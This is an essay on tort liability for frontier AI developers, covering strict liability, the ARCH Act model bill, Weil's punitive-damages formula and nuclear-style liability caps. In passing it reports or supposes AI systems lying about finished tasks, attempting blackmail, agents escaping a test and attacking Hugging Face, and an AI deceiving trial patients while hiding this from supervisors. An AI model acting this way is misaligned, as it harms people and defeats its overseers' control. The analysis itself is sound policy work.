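Most of the claims examined so far require proof that a developer was careless or that its product was defective. Strict liability requires neither, and courts already apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities. Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development as another such activity, and Ramakrishnan has made the most detailed case against doing so.

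### From reservoirs to tank cars

The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water broke through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay. They held that a person who collects something on his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, at least if collecting it is not a natural use of the land.

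American courts came to treat blasting similarly, because even a careful crew can't be sure where the rock will land. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), Washington's highest court extended strict liability to hauling petrol by road. A trailer full of petrol had come loose from its truck, and the explosion killed the 17-year-old driver of a car. One of the court's reasons was that a petrol fire tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

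Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- whether it creates a high risk of some harm to people or property;
- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being common;
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

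The leading case for refusing strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). Cyanamid shipped acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, by rail. A tank car leaked in a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost the railway almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner held that Cyanamid was not strictly liable. The chemical had not eaten through the car, so the leak was probably due to careless maintenance or inspection, which negligence suits can deter. Posner thought strict liability was useful where care can't remove the danger, because it gives a company a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

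The Restatement (Third) reduces the six factors to a two-part test in Section 20. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. According to the commentary, a small chance of enormous harm can be enough for the first part, so plaintiffs in AI cases would not have to show that a disaster was likely.

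### Training, internal use and release

Training is the hardest stage to fit into the test. A model that never leaves the developer's machines can't injure anyone outside. A plaintiff would need evidence that models access external systems during training, and that the best available isolation doesn't reliably prevent this. Otherwise, the danger comes from what the developer does with the model after training.

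There is more evidence about internal use. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 METR report in which companies said their models had got round constraints and lied about completing tasks. He also cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail and murder in invented scenarios, though researchers dispute what those experiments mean. OpenAI's agents did escape and attack Hugging Face, but they physically harmed nobody, and the breach closely resembles Cyanamid's leaking tank car. If better isolation would have stopped the agents, a court following Posner would leave the case to negligence. Repeated escapes from well-isolated tests at several companies would be much stronger evidence for strict liability.

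For a released model, the plaintiff would need evidence of what it does with its safeguards in place. Useful evidence would include trials comparing how far novices get on a dangerous biological task with and without the model, and attempts by skilled testers to defeat every known filter. But even strong evidence of danger might not satisfy the test, because the test concerns the risk that remains when everyone takes care, and a terrorist doesn't. The Restatement's commentary treats guns this way, on the grounds that the danger comes from their improper use and not from their sale. The test is therefore much better suited to a model that does harm on its own than to one that a criminal misuses.

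In states that still use the six factors, judges can also consider AI's value to the community. This makes it more plausible there that, as Calo predicts, judges who think AI is useful will not hold its makers strictly liable.

### Is frontier AI in common usage?

More than a billion people now use frontier AI models, but Weil argues that training and deploying them is still uncommon because very few companies have the enormous computing resources required. He expects the main dispute to be over how much risk remains after reasonable care.

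The commentary to Section 20 creates a problem for Weil's argument because it treats supplying electricity or gas as common usage even if only one company does it, since the wires and mains reach most homes. A developer could argue that a chatbot most households use is in common usage too. Weil could answer that few people would call running a nuclear reactor a common activity, even though most households use electricity from the grid. The outcome depends on whether the court describes the activity as offering a chatbot or as building a system that can help make a pathogen.

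The comparison with gas mains is weakest for a model that the developer uses only internally, since the public has no connection to it. It is strongest for the most popular released models, so a company could weaken the case for strict liability by exposing more people to its product. Ramakrishnan adds that more companies will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities, which will make the activity look less unusual. Under the Third Restatement, a finding of common usage rules out strict liability.

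### The case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. His first reason is that negligence is hard to prove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable step the developer could have taken to prevent the injury. There may be no such step when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

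Strict liability would also make causation easier to prove. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 5% chance of success with a careless developer's model and 4% with a careful one's, so the families lost. Suppose his chance would have been 2% without the model. Under strict liability, the court would compare 5% with 2%, which attributes 60% of successful attacks to the model, so the families could win. They would still lose if a rival's model would have helped him just as much.

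Weil's second reason is that some risk remains even when developers follow the best practice of the day. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) makes the related argument that the law of abnormally dangerous activities fits AI well because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Their ignorance is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the risk is "highly significant", and a court would want evidence of that too.

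The third reason concerns how much risky activity a company undertakes. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks courts will likewise examine how carefully a developer tested its model and ignore whether it should have built the model at all.

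Suppose a developer can release up to four models a year, and each carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion accident even with reasonable care. The expected harm is $200 million per model. The first release earns the developer $900 million, the second $500 million, the third $250 million and the fourth $100 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing if an accident happens, so it releases all four. Under strict liability, it releases only three, because the fourth would earn less than its expected harm.

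This advantage mostly disappears for the largest disasters. If each model instead had a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would still be $200 million. But a developer worth $500 billion would count only $10 million of that harm and release the fourth model anyway.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because the other defence would invite the question of why they released the model.

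He is probably right about a release the developer knew was dangerous. His argument is weaker when a developer decides to train one more model after the last few did no harm. Judges can rule that a company has no duty to avoid making a product at all, and they would be more tempted to do so if the product were popular.

### Coding lessons and outside benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns misuse. Suppose a beginner learns to code from a model, becomes good enough to hack a crypto wallet, and steals its contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although it only provided a good tutor. He also imagines a university that carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would, or should, make the original developer pay if a patient is harmed.

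Weil's narrower version would hold a developer liable for foreseeable harm that arises from the inherent danger of its activity, which he describes as creating powerful systems that nobody understands. That should exclude the coding lessons, since the model did what a good tutor does. It might include the hospital attack, because the criminal got past a filter that the developer couldn't make reliable. But the boundary is unclear, because without a filter the model would simply have followed the criminal's instructions, and it would be odd if leaving out the filter put the attack outside the rule.

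Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do, even though they don't receive all the benefits they create. If the fourth release in the example also brought $150 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, the total benefit would be $250 million against $200 million in expected harm. Society should want that release, but strict liability would still prevent it.

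Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of the harm. This doesn't answer the objection when the benefits go to other people, and for those cases he suggests subsidies. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work, because liability also affects what a model does for each user. If someone asks for code that is probably harmless but could be used in an attack, a strictly liable developer has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its general subsidy is. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would help, and no government is likely to run one well.

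Another objection is that strict liability is hard to insure. A general-purpose model has so many uses that neither its developer nor an insurer can foresee all the ways it might do harm. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have. Victims could be worse off if the gain in safety were worth less than the cost of the extra insurance.

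These objections are much weaker against a rule limited to exceptional dangers, such as a model's ability to design new pathogens. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different AI harms should fall under different rules, including strict liability for some. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. He also thinks that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities could sometimes be justified because it would help defenders more than attackers. Negligence, unlike strict liability, would take that benefit into account.

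### The ARCH Act

A legislature could avoid classifying abilities by limiting strict liability to harms above a certain size. The Future of Life Institute took this approach in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for states published in July 2026. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to apply either Restatement test.

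The Act covers harm that passes any one of four thresholds:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. A hundred unconnected suicides in a year could therefore count as one catastrophe if the developer's chatbots had caused them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, gives a very different example, a bioweapon. The first families to sue may not know whether the total will reach 100.

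Only frontier developers can be liable under the Act. A company qualifies if it has carried out a training run above a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The summary implies that the harmful model itself must have passed the computing threshold, but the bill's text doesn't require that, so a company that had once trained a very large model could be strictly liable for a much smaller one.

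Frontier developers that contributed to the same model are jointly and severally liable, and a developer that pays damages can recover a share from the others. The rule also covers a company whose model another developer distilled, meaning that the other developer trained a new model on the older one's answers. The Act excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote.

Under the Act's open-weights clause, a developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them or of any model derived from them. Five years is a long time in AI, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if a danger emerges. But the clause could also favour open developers if it replaces the Act's general rule, which has no time limit and doesn't mention foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the clause replaces that rule or adds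 to it.

The Act exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that build on a model, as long as they are independent of the developer, but they can still be sued under other laws. Suppose a start-up strips the safeguards from an open model and a customer uses it to kill 200 people. The original developer would owe full compensation under the Act, but to get compensation from the start-up, the victims would have to prove that it was careless. The exemption protects small firms from costs they can't bear, but it also reduces their reason to be careful.

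The Act also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer. The clause is meant to stop developers from shifting liability costs to their customers. Read literally, it would also void liability insurance, because insurers promise to do those things. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but the drafters should add an exception for insurance.

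The thresholds answer part of Ramakrishnan's case, because the theft from the crypto wallet would fall far below them. The thresholds don't answer his point about benefits to others, and they limit strict liability to the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. The Act should work best for losses between about $1 billion and whatever the developer is worth. For larger losses, the Act adds little deterrence, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

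### The hospital case under the Act

Eleven deaths are too few to meet the first threshold, and the attack probably caused much less than $1 billion in property damage. The families' claim would depend on whether shutting down the hospital group was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act uses a federal definition that covers systems vital to the whole country, and adds assets whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the state's own security, economy, public health or safety. A group that ran most of a small state's emergency departments might qualify, but one with three hospitals in a large state probably would not.

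If the group qualified, the families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, and the developer would argue that the criminal did. The Act has no rule for a criminal's intervention, although the bioweapon example suggests that the institute wants developers to pay in such cases. If the families won, they could collect their whole $100 million from the developer. If the group was too small to qualify, they would have to prove negligence, even though their relatives had died in the same way.

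The Act would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody. It would probably not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooting either, unless OpenAI's models had caused at least 92 other deaths within the same twelve months.

### State bills

Most state proposals take a different approach. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply products liability to AI, and others that would make companies liable for misleading answers from their customer-service chatbots.

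A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, comes closer to strict liability for frontier developers. It would hold them liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, if the model did something that would be a tort had a person done it. This resembles an employer's liability for its staff more than strict liability for blasting, and it doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. If an AI agent attacked a hospital without anyone telling it to, the family of a single injured patient might be able to sue under the bill.

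## Could punitive damages for small accidents price in a catastrophe?

Strict liability does little about a disaster that the developer could never pay for. Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of one earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. If a developer causes a harm it can pay for, and the same conduct risked a larger one it couldn't, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the larger harm to the victim's compensation. Weil set out the idea in a January 2024 draft, and a later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*.

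Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining without telling its human supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil thinks the developer should also pay for the worse harm that a system willing to do this might have caused. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, but had no good reason to be sure that a failure would harm only a few hundred patients.

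### The formula

The economics come from A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). Suppose a factory secretly dumps waste, does $100,000 of harm each time, and has to pay only one time in four. Ordinary damages cost it $25,000 per dumping on average, which is too little to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell would divide the harm, H, by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay, p:

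total damages = H / p

When its victims win, the factory would pay $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive.

Human extinction also escapes liability, but here p is zero and the division is impossible. Weil therefore moves the expected cost of extinction onto related accidents that the developer can pay for. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

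S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected cost of all the harms too large to compensate, with each harm multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of accident is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected harm from such accidents also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
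- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable accidents.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. Extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm, N, is $80 billion. If the developer can also expect 100 smaller accidents, all equally harmful and equally related to the catastrophic risk, each would carry $800 million in punitive damages.

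Suppose that only half of those accidents involve deception like the clinical trial's, with an elasticity of 1, and that the other half are ordinary mistakes with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is then 0.6. Punitive damages would be about $1.33 billion for each deception case and about $267 million for each ordinary mistake, which still totals $80 billion. The developer therefore gains most by preventing the accidents most closely related to catastrophe.

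The formula works poorly when smaller accidents are unlikely. If the chance of one is only 1%, the punitive damages for it would have to be $8 trillion, which no firm can pay. A developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $5 billion (1% of $500 billion) for an $80 billion risk, so the judgment-proof problem returns. That developer could pay the punitive damages in full only if the chance of a smaller accident were at least 16%.

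Weil's advice on estimating CT makes this worse. He expects a developer to withdraw a system after its first bad failure, so he thinks a jury could use the harm the system actually did. In the 1% case, the jury would then charge the developer the full $80 billion for the accident instead of $8 trillion. The developer could pay that, but before the accident it would have expected to pay only $800 million, a hundredth of the risk. To preserve the deterrent, the jury would have to estimate the probability of the accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

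### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a cruder rule. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it escapes human control. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, argues that so many things must go wrong for this to happen that each full disaster should have many near-misses around it, in which only some of them do. Developers that had to pay heavily for near-misses would also work to prevent the worst case. He proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages, D, of

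D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the victims' harm, and lawmakers would choose M (above zero) and F (above one). The exponent k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Six are that the system was improving itself, acting as an agent, handling a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, fighting its owners for control or stealing other people's property. The other two are that its values had changed greatly and that its owners monitored it negligently.

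Suppose M is $1 million, F is 5 and an agent does $4 million of harm. The developer owes $625 million if three conditions are met and $3.125 billion if four are. The amount owed could therefore depend on whether a court decides that a system with a fairly broad set of skills has "wide scope".

Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In the AXRP interview, Weil objects that several of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of their discretion, and that weighting the conditions equally is arbitrary. He is right, but his own formula, though meant to calculate the right quantity, needs inputs that are very hard to estimate. He would be happy for a legislature to make juries follow a simpler formula if somebody found a good one, but he doesn't think anybody has.

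Hanson, who isn't especially worried about foom himself, designed his rule to impose little burden if the risk turns out to be low. A response, also titled *Foom Liability*, initially treats the rule as a near-total ban on advanced AI but concludes that it would modestly improve on any likely pause or ban.

### Estimating one in a million

Weil would use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model, given what it knew or should have known. Evaluators can use the later accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but he tells them not to change their probability estimate because the accident happened. He is a little less strict in the AXRP interview, where he would let a jury infer something about what the developer should have known from how the system failed.

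Expert witnesses would examine each route to a catastrophe separately, estimating the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both are 1 in 1,000, the route's probability is one in a million. Multiplying each route's probability by its harm and adding the results gives a minimum for N, since there may be routes that nobody examined. Weil would also have experts look for more general warning signs, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems.

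He asks technical safety researchers to develop these tests, and names METR and Apollo Research as groups that could run them. He also wants research on the elasticities. For example, if spending $1 million would have made deception in clinical trials 20% less likely, how much would it have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and how does that compare with preventing some other accident by the same model?

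Testing alone can't establish the smallest of these probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million trials, a laboratory needs about three million trials without a failure. Each trial would have to resemble a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and the model would have to believe it was real. Much of the estimate would therefore depend on expert judgement, and experts disagree enormously. N is $8 trillion if the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but $80 million if it is 1 in a billion.

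Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate. Companies respond to what they expect to pay, so errors do little damage unless awards are too high or too low on average, and juries already put figures on things like pain and suffering. But nobody could check the awards for this kind of bias, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. High and low errors also don't cancel out when a company's assets limit what it pays. If one jury awards $8 trillion and another $80 million, a developer worth $500 billion pays only a sixteenth of the first award but all of the second.

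His better reply is that a regulator must make the same estimate and also decide what the developer should do. That is true of detailed safety rules but less true of a simple one, such as a requirement to isolate dangerous tests properly, which a regulator can justify without knowing whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in a billion.

The court would also need to know which harms are too large to compensate. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let a developer raise it by proving that it could insure more. Valuing the deaths is also a problem, because in almost every state, wrongful-death damages exclude the value of life to the person who died. If courts applied that rule literally, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil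 doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Recklessness

Under current law, a court can award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil's proposal works only if courts can award them without either, since the developer in the clinical trial case may have been quite careful.

Weil argues that punitive damages should make up for weak deterrence, and that compensation can deter too little whatever the developer's state of mind. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn a wrongdoer, and it seems odd to condemn a company that wasn't careless. Some developers would meet the existing test for punitive damages. A jury could well find a company reckless if it refused a cheap precaution after its own staff had warned of a catastrophic danger. But such companies are only part of the problem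 Weil wants to solve.

A state legislature could remove this obstacle by statute. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to do it, partly because they never took up Polinsky and Shavell's advice. He concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He is more hopeful about reform if politicians are considering a ban or pause on AI development, because making companies pay for their risks would then look moderate.

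### Constitutional limits

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. He won $4,000 in compensation and, after an appeal, $2 million in punitive damages. The Court found the punitive award grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct.

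*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. An insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers, who won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court threw out the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly with an argument close to Polinsky and Shavell's, that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court held that this had no bearing on whether the award was proportionate to the harm.

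If a patient in the clinical trial had suffered $10 million of harm, an extra $800 million in punitive damages would be 80 times the compensation. A nine-to-one limit would reduce the punitive damages to $90 million.

*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. TXO, an oil and gas company, made a bogus claim to mineral rights to pay its partners less. The partners' actual loss was $19,000, but the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages. The leading opinion cited the millions they would have lost if the scheme had worked. It gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and said a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. That example is very close to Weil's idea of a near-miss.

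But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits that reasoning. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the case. It added that "potential harm" in cases like *TXO* means potential harm to the plaintiff. Jurors may consider the danger to others only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

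This is the most serious legal obstacle to Weil's proposal, because N consists almost entirely of harm to other people. In the extinction example, the plaintiff's own share is one life, valued at $10 million, or $10 after discounting for probability. A jury could treat a risk to all of humanity as extremely reprehensible, but it couldn't use the other 7,999,999,999 lives to calculate the award.

A statute would help by giving companies fair notice of how severely a state may punish them, which was one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*. Legislators could also set high civil penalties for the same conduct, which would make a large punitive award seem less disproportionate. It is much less clear that an 80-to-1 ratio would be constitutional even with a statute, and no statute can overrule *Williams*.

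A legislature could avoid the limit in *Williams* by creating a civil penalty that the state collects, since the state can act for everyone the developer put at risk. Because the Constitution forbids excessive fines, a court would still ask whether $800 million was grossly out of proportion to the offence, but it would compare the penalty with the danger to the public rather than with one patient's injuries. Weil's suggestion of paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund wouldn't be enough, because Oregon was already entitled to a share of the award in *Williams* and that didn't change how the Court treated harm to strangers.

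### If there is no warning

Weil's proposal depends on developers expecting smaller accidents before a catastrophe, but he says the accidents don't have to happen. A developer that expects to pay $800 million for each one may prevent them all and never pay. Still, Weil grants that a few real cases would make the threat more predictable.

He gives several reasons to expect warnings. A system may care only about a narrow goal, like finishing the clinical trial, and not mind being caught once it has succeeded. One that does want power may try to take it before it is strong enough to succeed, because it expects its developer to retrain it. Even if one system would give no warning, a very similar one might.

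The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 support Weil's argument because they show that current models misbehave in ways that people notice and could sue over. They are weaker evidence about more capable models, which could do more harm and might be better at hiding what they do. If so, N in the formula would rise while CT fell, and the addition to each award would soon exceed what any developer could pay. Weil told AXRP that risks that are unlikely to come with warnings need other policies.

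### Hiding the symptoms

Developers might also eliminate the small accidents without removing the large risk. Weil describes a laboratory whose pre-release tests suggest that its new model is misaligned. The cheapest response is to train away the particular behaviour the tests caught, but this would almost certainly not fix the underlying fault. Retraining from an earlier version would cost more, and waiting until researchers have better tools would cost the most. Weil wants the more cautious staff to be able to argue that the expensive option is also the profitable one.

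His formula does give them an argument. If the cheap fix halves the expected number of accidents from 100 to 50 but doesn't reduce the risk of extinction, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double from $800 million to $1.6 billion. The developer expects to pay less in ordinary compensation but the same $80 billion in punitive damages.

That works only while the developer can afford the awards. Suppose the cheap fix lowers the chance of a single warning accident from 16% to 1%. For the developer worth $500 billion, expected punitive damages fall from $80 billion to $5 billion. The company gains $75 billion from a fix that leaves the risk of extinction unchanged and benefits no one else. The elasticities don't solve this, since they only determine how the total damages are divided between accidents.

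### Could the Hugging Face breach support an award?

The Hugging Face breach did little lasting damage. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the data known to be compromised by late July was fairly harmless. Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that courts should consider punitive damages in such cases, scaled to the catastrophic risk.

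He concedes that the risk may have been small, because the agents seemed to pursue only the answers to their test. But OpenAI had weakened the model's safeguards and the agents had escaped, so their narrow goals were the only protection left. Under his approach, the jury would have to ask how confident OpenAI could have been about those goals before it ran the test.

Hugging Face would first need to win an ordinary claim. If the economic-loss rule barred recovery of its clean-up costs and it had no other compensable loss, both CP and the punitive award would be zero, however dangerous the escape had been. Hanson's formula avoids this result because M is always above zero, but a legislature would have to enact it.

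Suppose instead that Hugging Face proved $5 million in losses, and that the test could be expected to cause no other compensable harm. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, Weil's formula would produce punitive damages of $80 billion, or 16,000 times the compensation. A nine-to-one limit would allow $45 million, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.8 billion. *Gore* permits a higher ratio when a particularly egregious act causes only a small financial loss. But OpenAI would answer that its conduct wasn't egregious, and Weil doubts that weakening the safeguards for a test was even unreasonable.

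For the same reason, Hugging Face would struggle to prove recklessness, but the next victim might find it easier. Calo said in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that it shouldn't be so hard to prove that a developer could have anticipated such an incident "now that it's begun to happen". A developer that repeated OpenAI's test with the same weak isolation would know what could go wrong.

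Punitive damages also require someone to sue. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told reporters at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for now. Its losses may not justify the expense of a lawsuit, and a court might never allow the large award. A state seeking a civil penalty wouldn't need the victim to sue.

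## Would nuclear-style liability caps suit frontier AI?

Weil's punitive damages would make a developer pay far more than the cost of the harm it did. In 1957 Congress offered the nuclear industry almost the opposite with the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor owners must guarantee that a large sum is available for victims, and in return they never owe more than that sum. Electricity companies had been reluctant to build reactors because one accident could have bankrupted them and they couldn't buy enough insurance. Congress has renewed the Act several times, and it now runs until the end of 2065. Some scholars want a similar bargain for frontier AI.

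### Where the money comes from

Suppose a reactor accident contaminates a town and forces everyone to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains who would pay the residents, and in what order:

1. The owner's insurance pays the first $500 million. Every reactor site must have this cover, which costs about $1.5 million a year on average.
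2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share any further claims, whichever reactor failed, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that the claims may be larger still, each owner pays up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Above the total of roughly $16 billion, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether the victims need more help.

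The payments in the second step are called "retrospective premiums" because the industry insures itself and owners pay only when damage from an accident exceeds the first layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The American Nuclear Society notes that owners would pay in annual instalments. These are capped at about $25 million per reactor, so owners would take about seven years to pay the full amount.

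In 1957 the government promised $500 million on top of $60 million in private insurance, but from 1975 Congress gradually replaced that promise with the retrospective premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as covering the top layer today, which overstates its commitment for commercial reactors. Congress has committed itself only to consider further compensation, and a future Congress could pay little or charge the industry more.

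### One defendant and fewer defences

A reactor accident might be the fault of the operator, the designer or the company that made a faulty valve. Channelling puts the cost on the operator, so suppliers don't each need insurance against the same accident. In the United States, victims can still sue the suppliers, but the operator's insurance and the shared fund pay on behalf of whoever is liable. Nuclear treaties go further and generally allow claims only against the operator.

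If the law channelled liability to the developer in the hospital case, the families wouldn't have to sue the hospital group or the cloud host. Tsalidis would instead authorise joint and several liability across the AI supply chain. That gives victims more companies to collect from, but every company then needs cover for the same disaster. Under channelling, however, a firm that strips out a model's safeguards has less liability to fear. Trout and colleagues note that the liable party can usually still try to recover money from others, which would restore some of the pressure on that firm.

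The Act also makes claims easier to win after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The companies then give up any defence based on their own care or the victim's carelessness, which makes their liability strict in practice. But this applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares that such an event has happened. It refused after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, so the people who sued had to rely on ordinary state law. An AI statute with a similar trigger could disappoint claimants in the same way, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

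### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), an environmental group, a union and 40 people who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, then $560 million. A trial judge ruled that the cap violated due process, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsibility.

The Supreme Court reversed his ruling, holding that a cap was a rational way to attract private investment and that victims received a fair substitute for their ordinary rights. The Act gave them an assured fund, fewer defences to overcome and a promise that Congress would act if the fund ran out, whereas a company sued for unlimited damages might have been unable to pay. The Court also doubted that the cap would make owners careless, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed them and an accident would destroy their own expensive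 plant.

A federal cap for AI would probably survive a similar challenge if victims got something comparable in return. But the Court's reasons for expecting companies to be careful apply poorly to AI developers, because no federal agency licenses frontier models and a developer's data centres would usually survive a disaster its model caused. Some states would have more trouble enacting a cap because their constitutions, like Arizona's, forbid limits on damages for death or injury.

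### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but little radiation escaped. Insurers had $140 million available and started paying evacuated families' living costs within days. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. About 2,000 people claimed that radiation had made them ill, but the courts found too little evidence. The insurance worked well for this small accident, but reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, so nobody knows how smoothly they would pay $15 billion.

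Japan had no liability cap when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The operator, TEPCO, was liable regardless of fault, but the law required it to have only ¥120 billion of cover for the plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, or very roughly $70 billion. The government kept TEPCO from failing by setting up a public body to provide the money, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are repaying over decades. The government also took majority control of TEPCO in 2012. Victims received far more than TEPCO could have paid alone, and more than four times what the American fund holds today.

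Fukushima also suggests that unlimited liability does not always make companies careful. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but it did not build defences against one.

### What is a cap worth to the industry?

A cap is a subsidy because it relieves companies of losses they might otherwise have to pay. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the American cap was worth about $22 million per reactor per year after Congress raised it in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

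The estimates vary so widely because they depend on how often accidents larger than any in American history would occur. An estimate for AI would be even less reliable.

### A cap after the event

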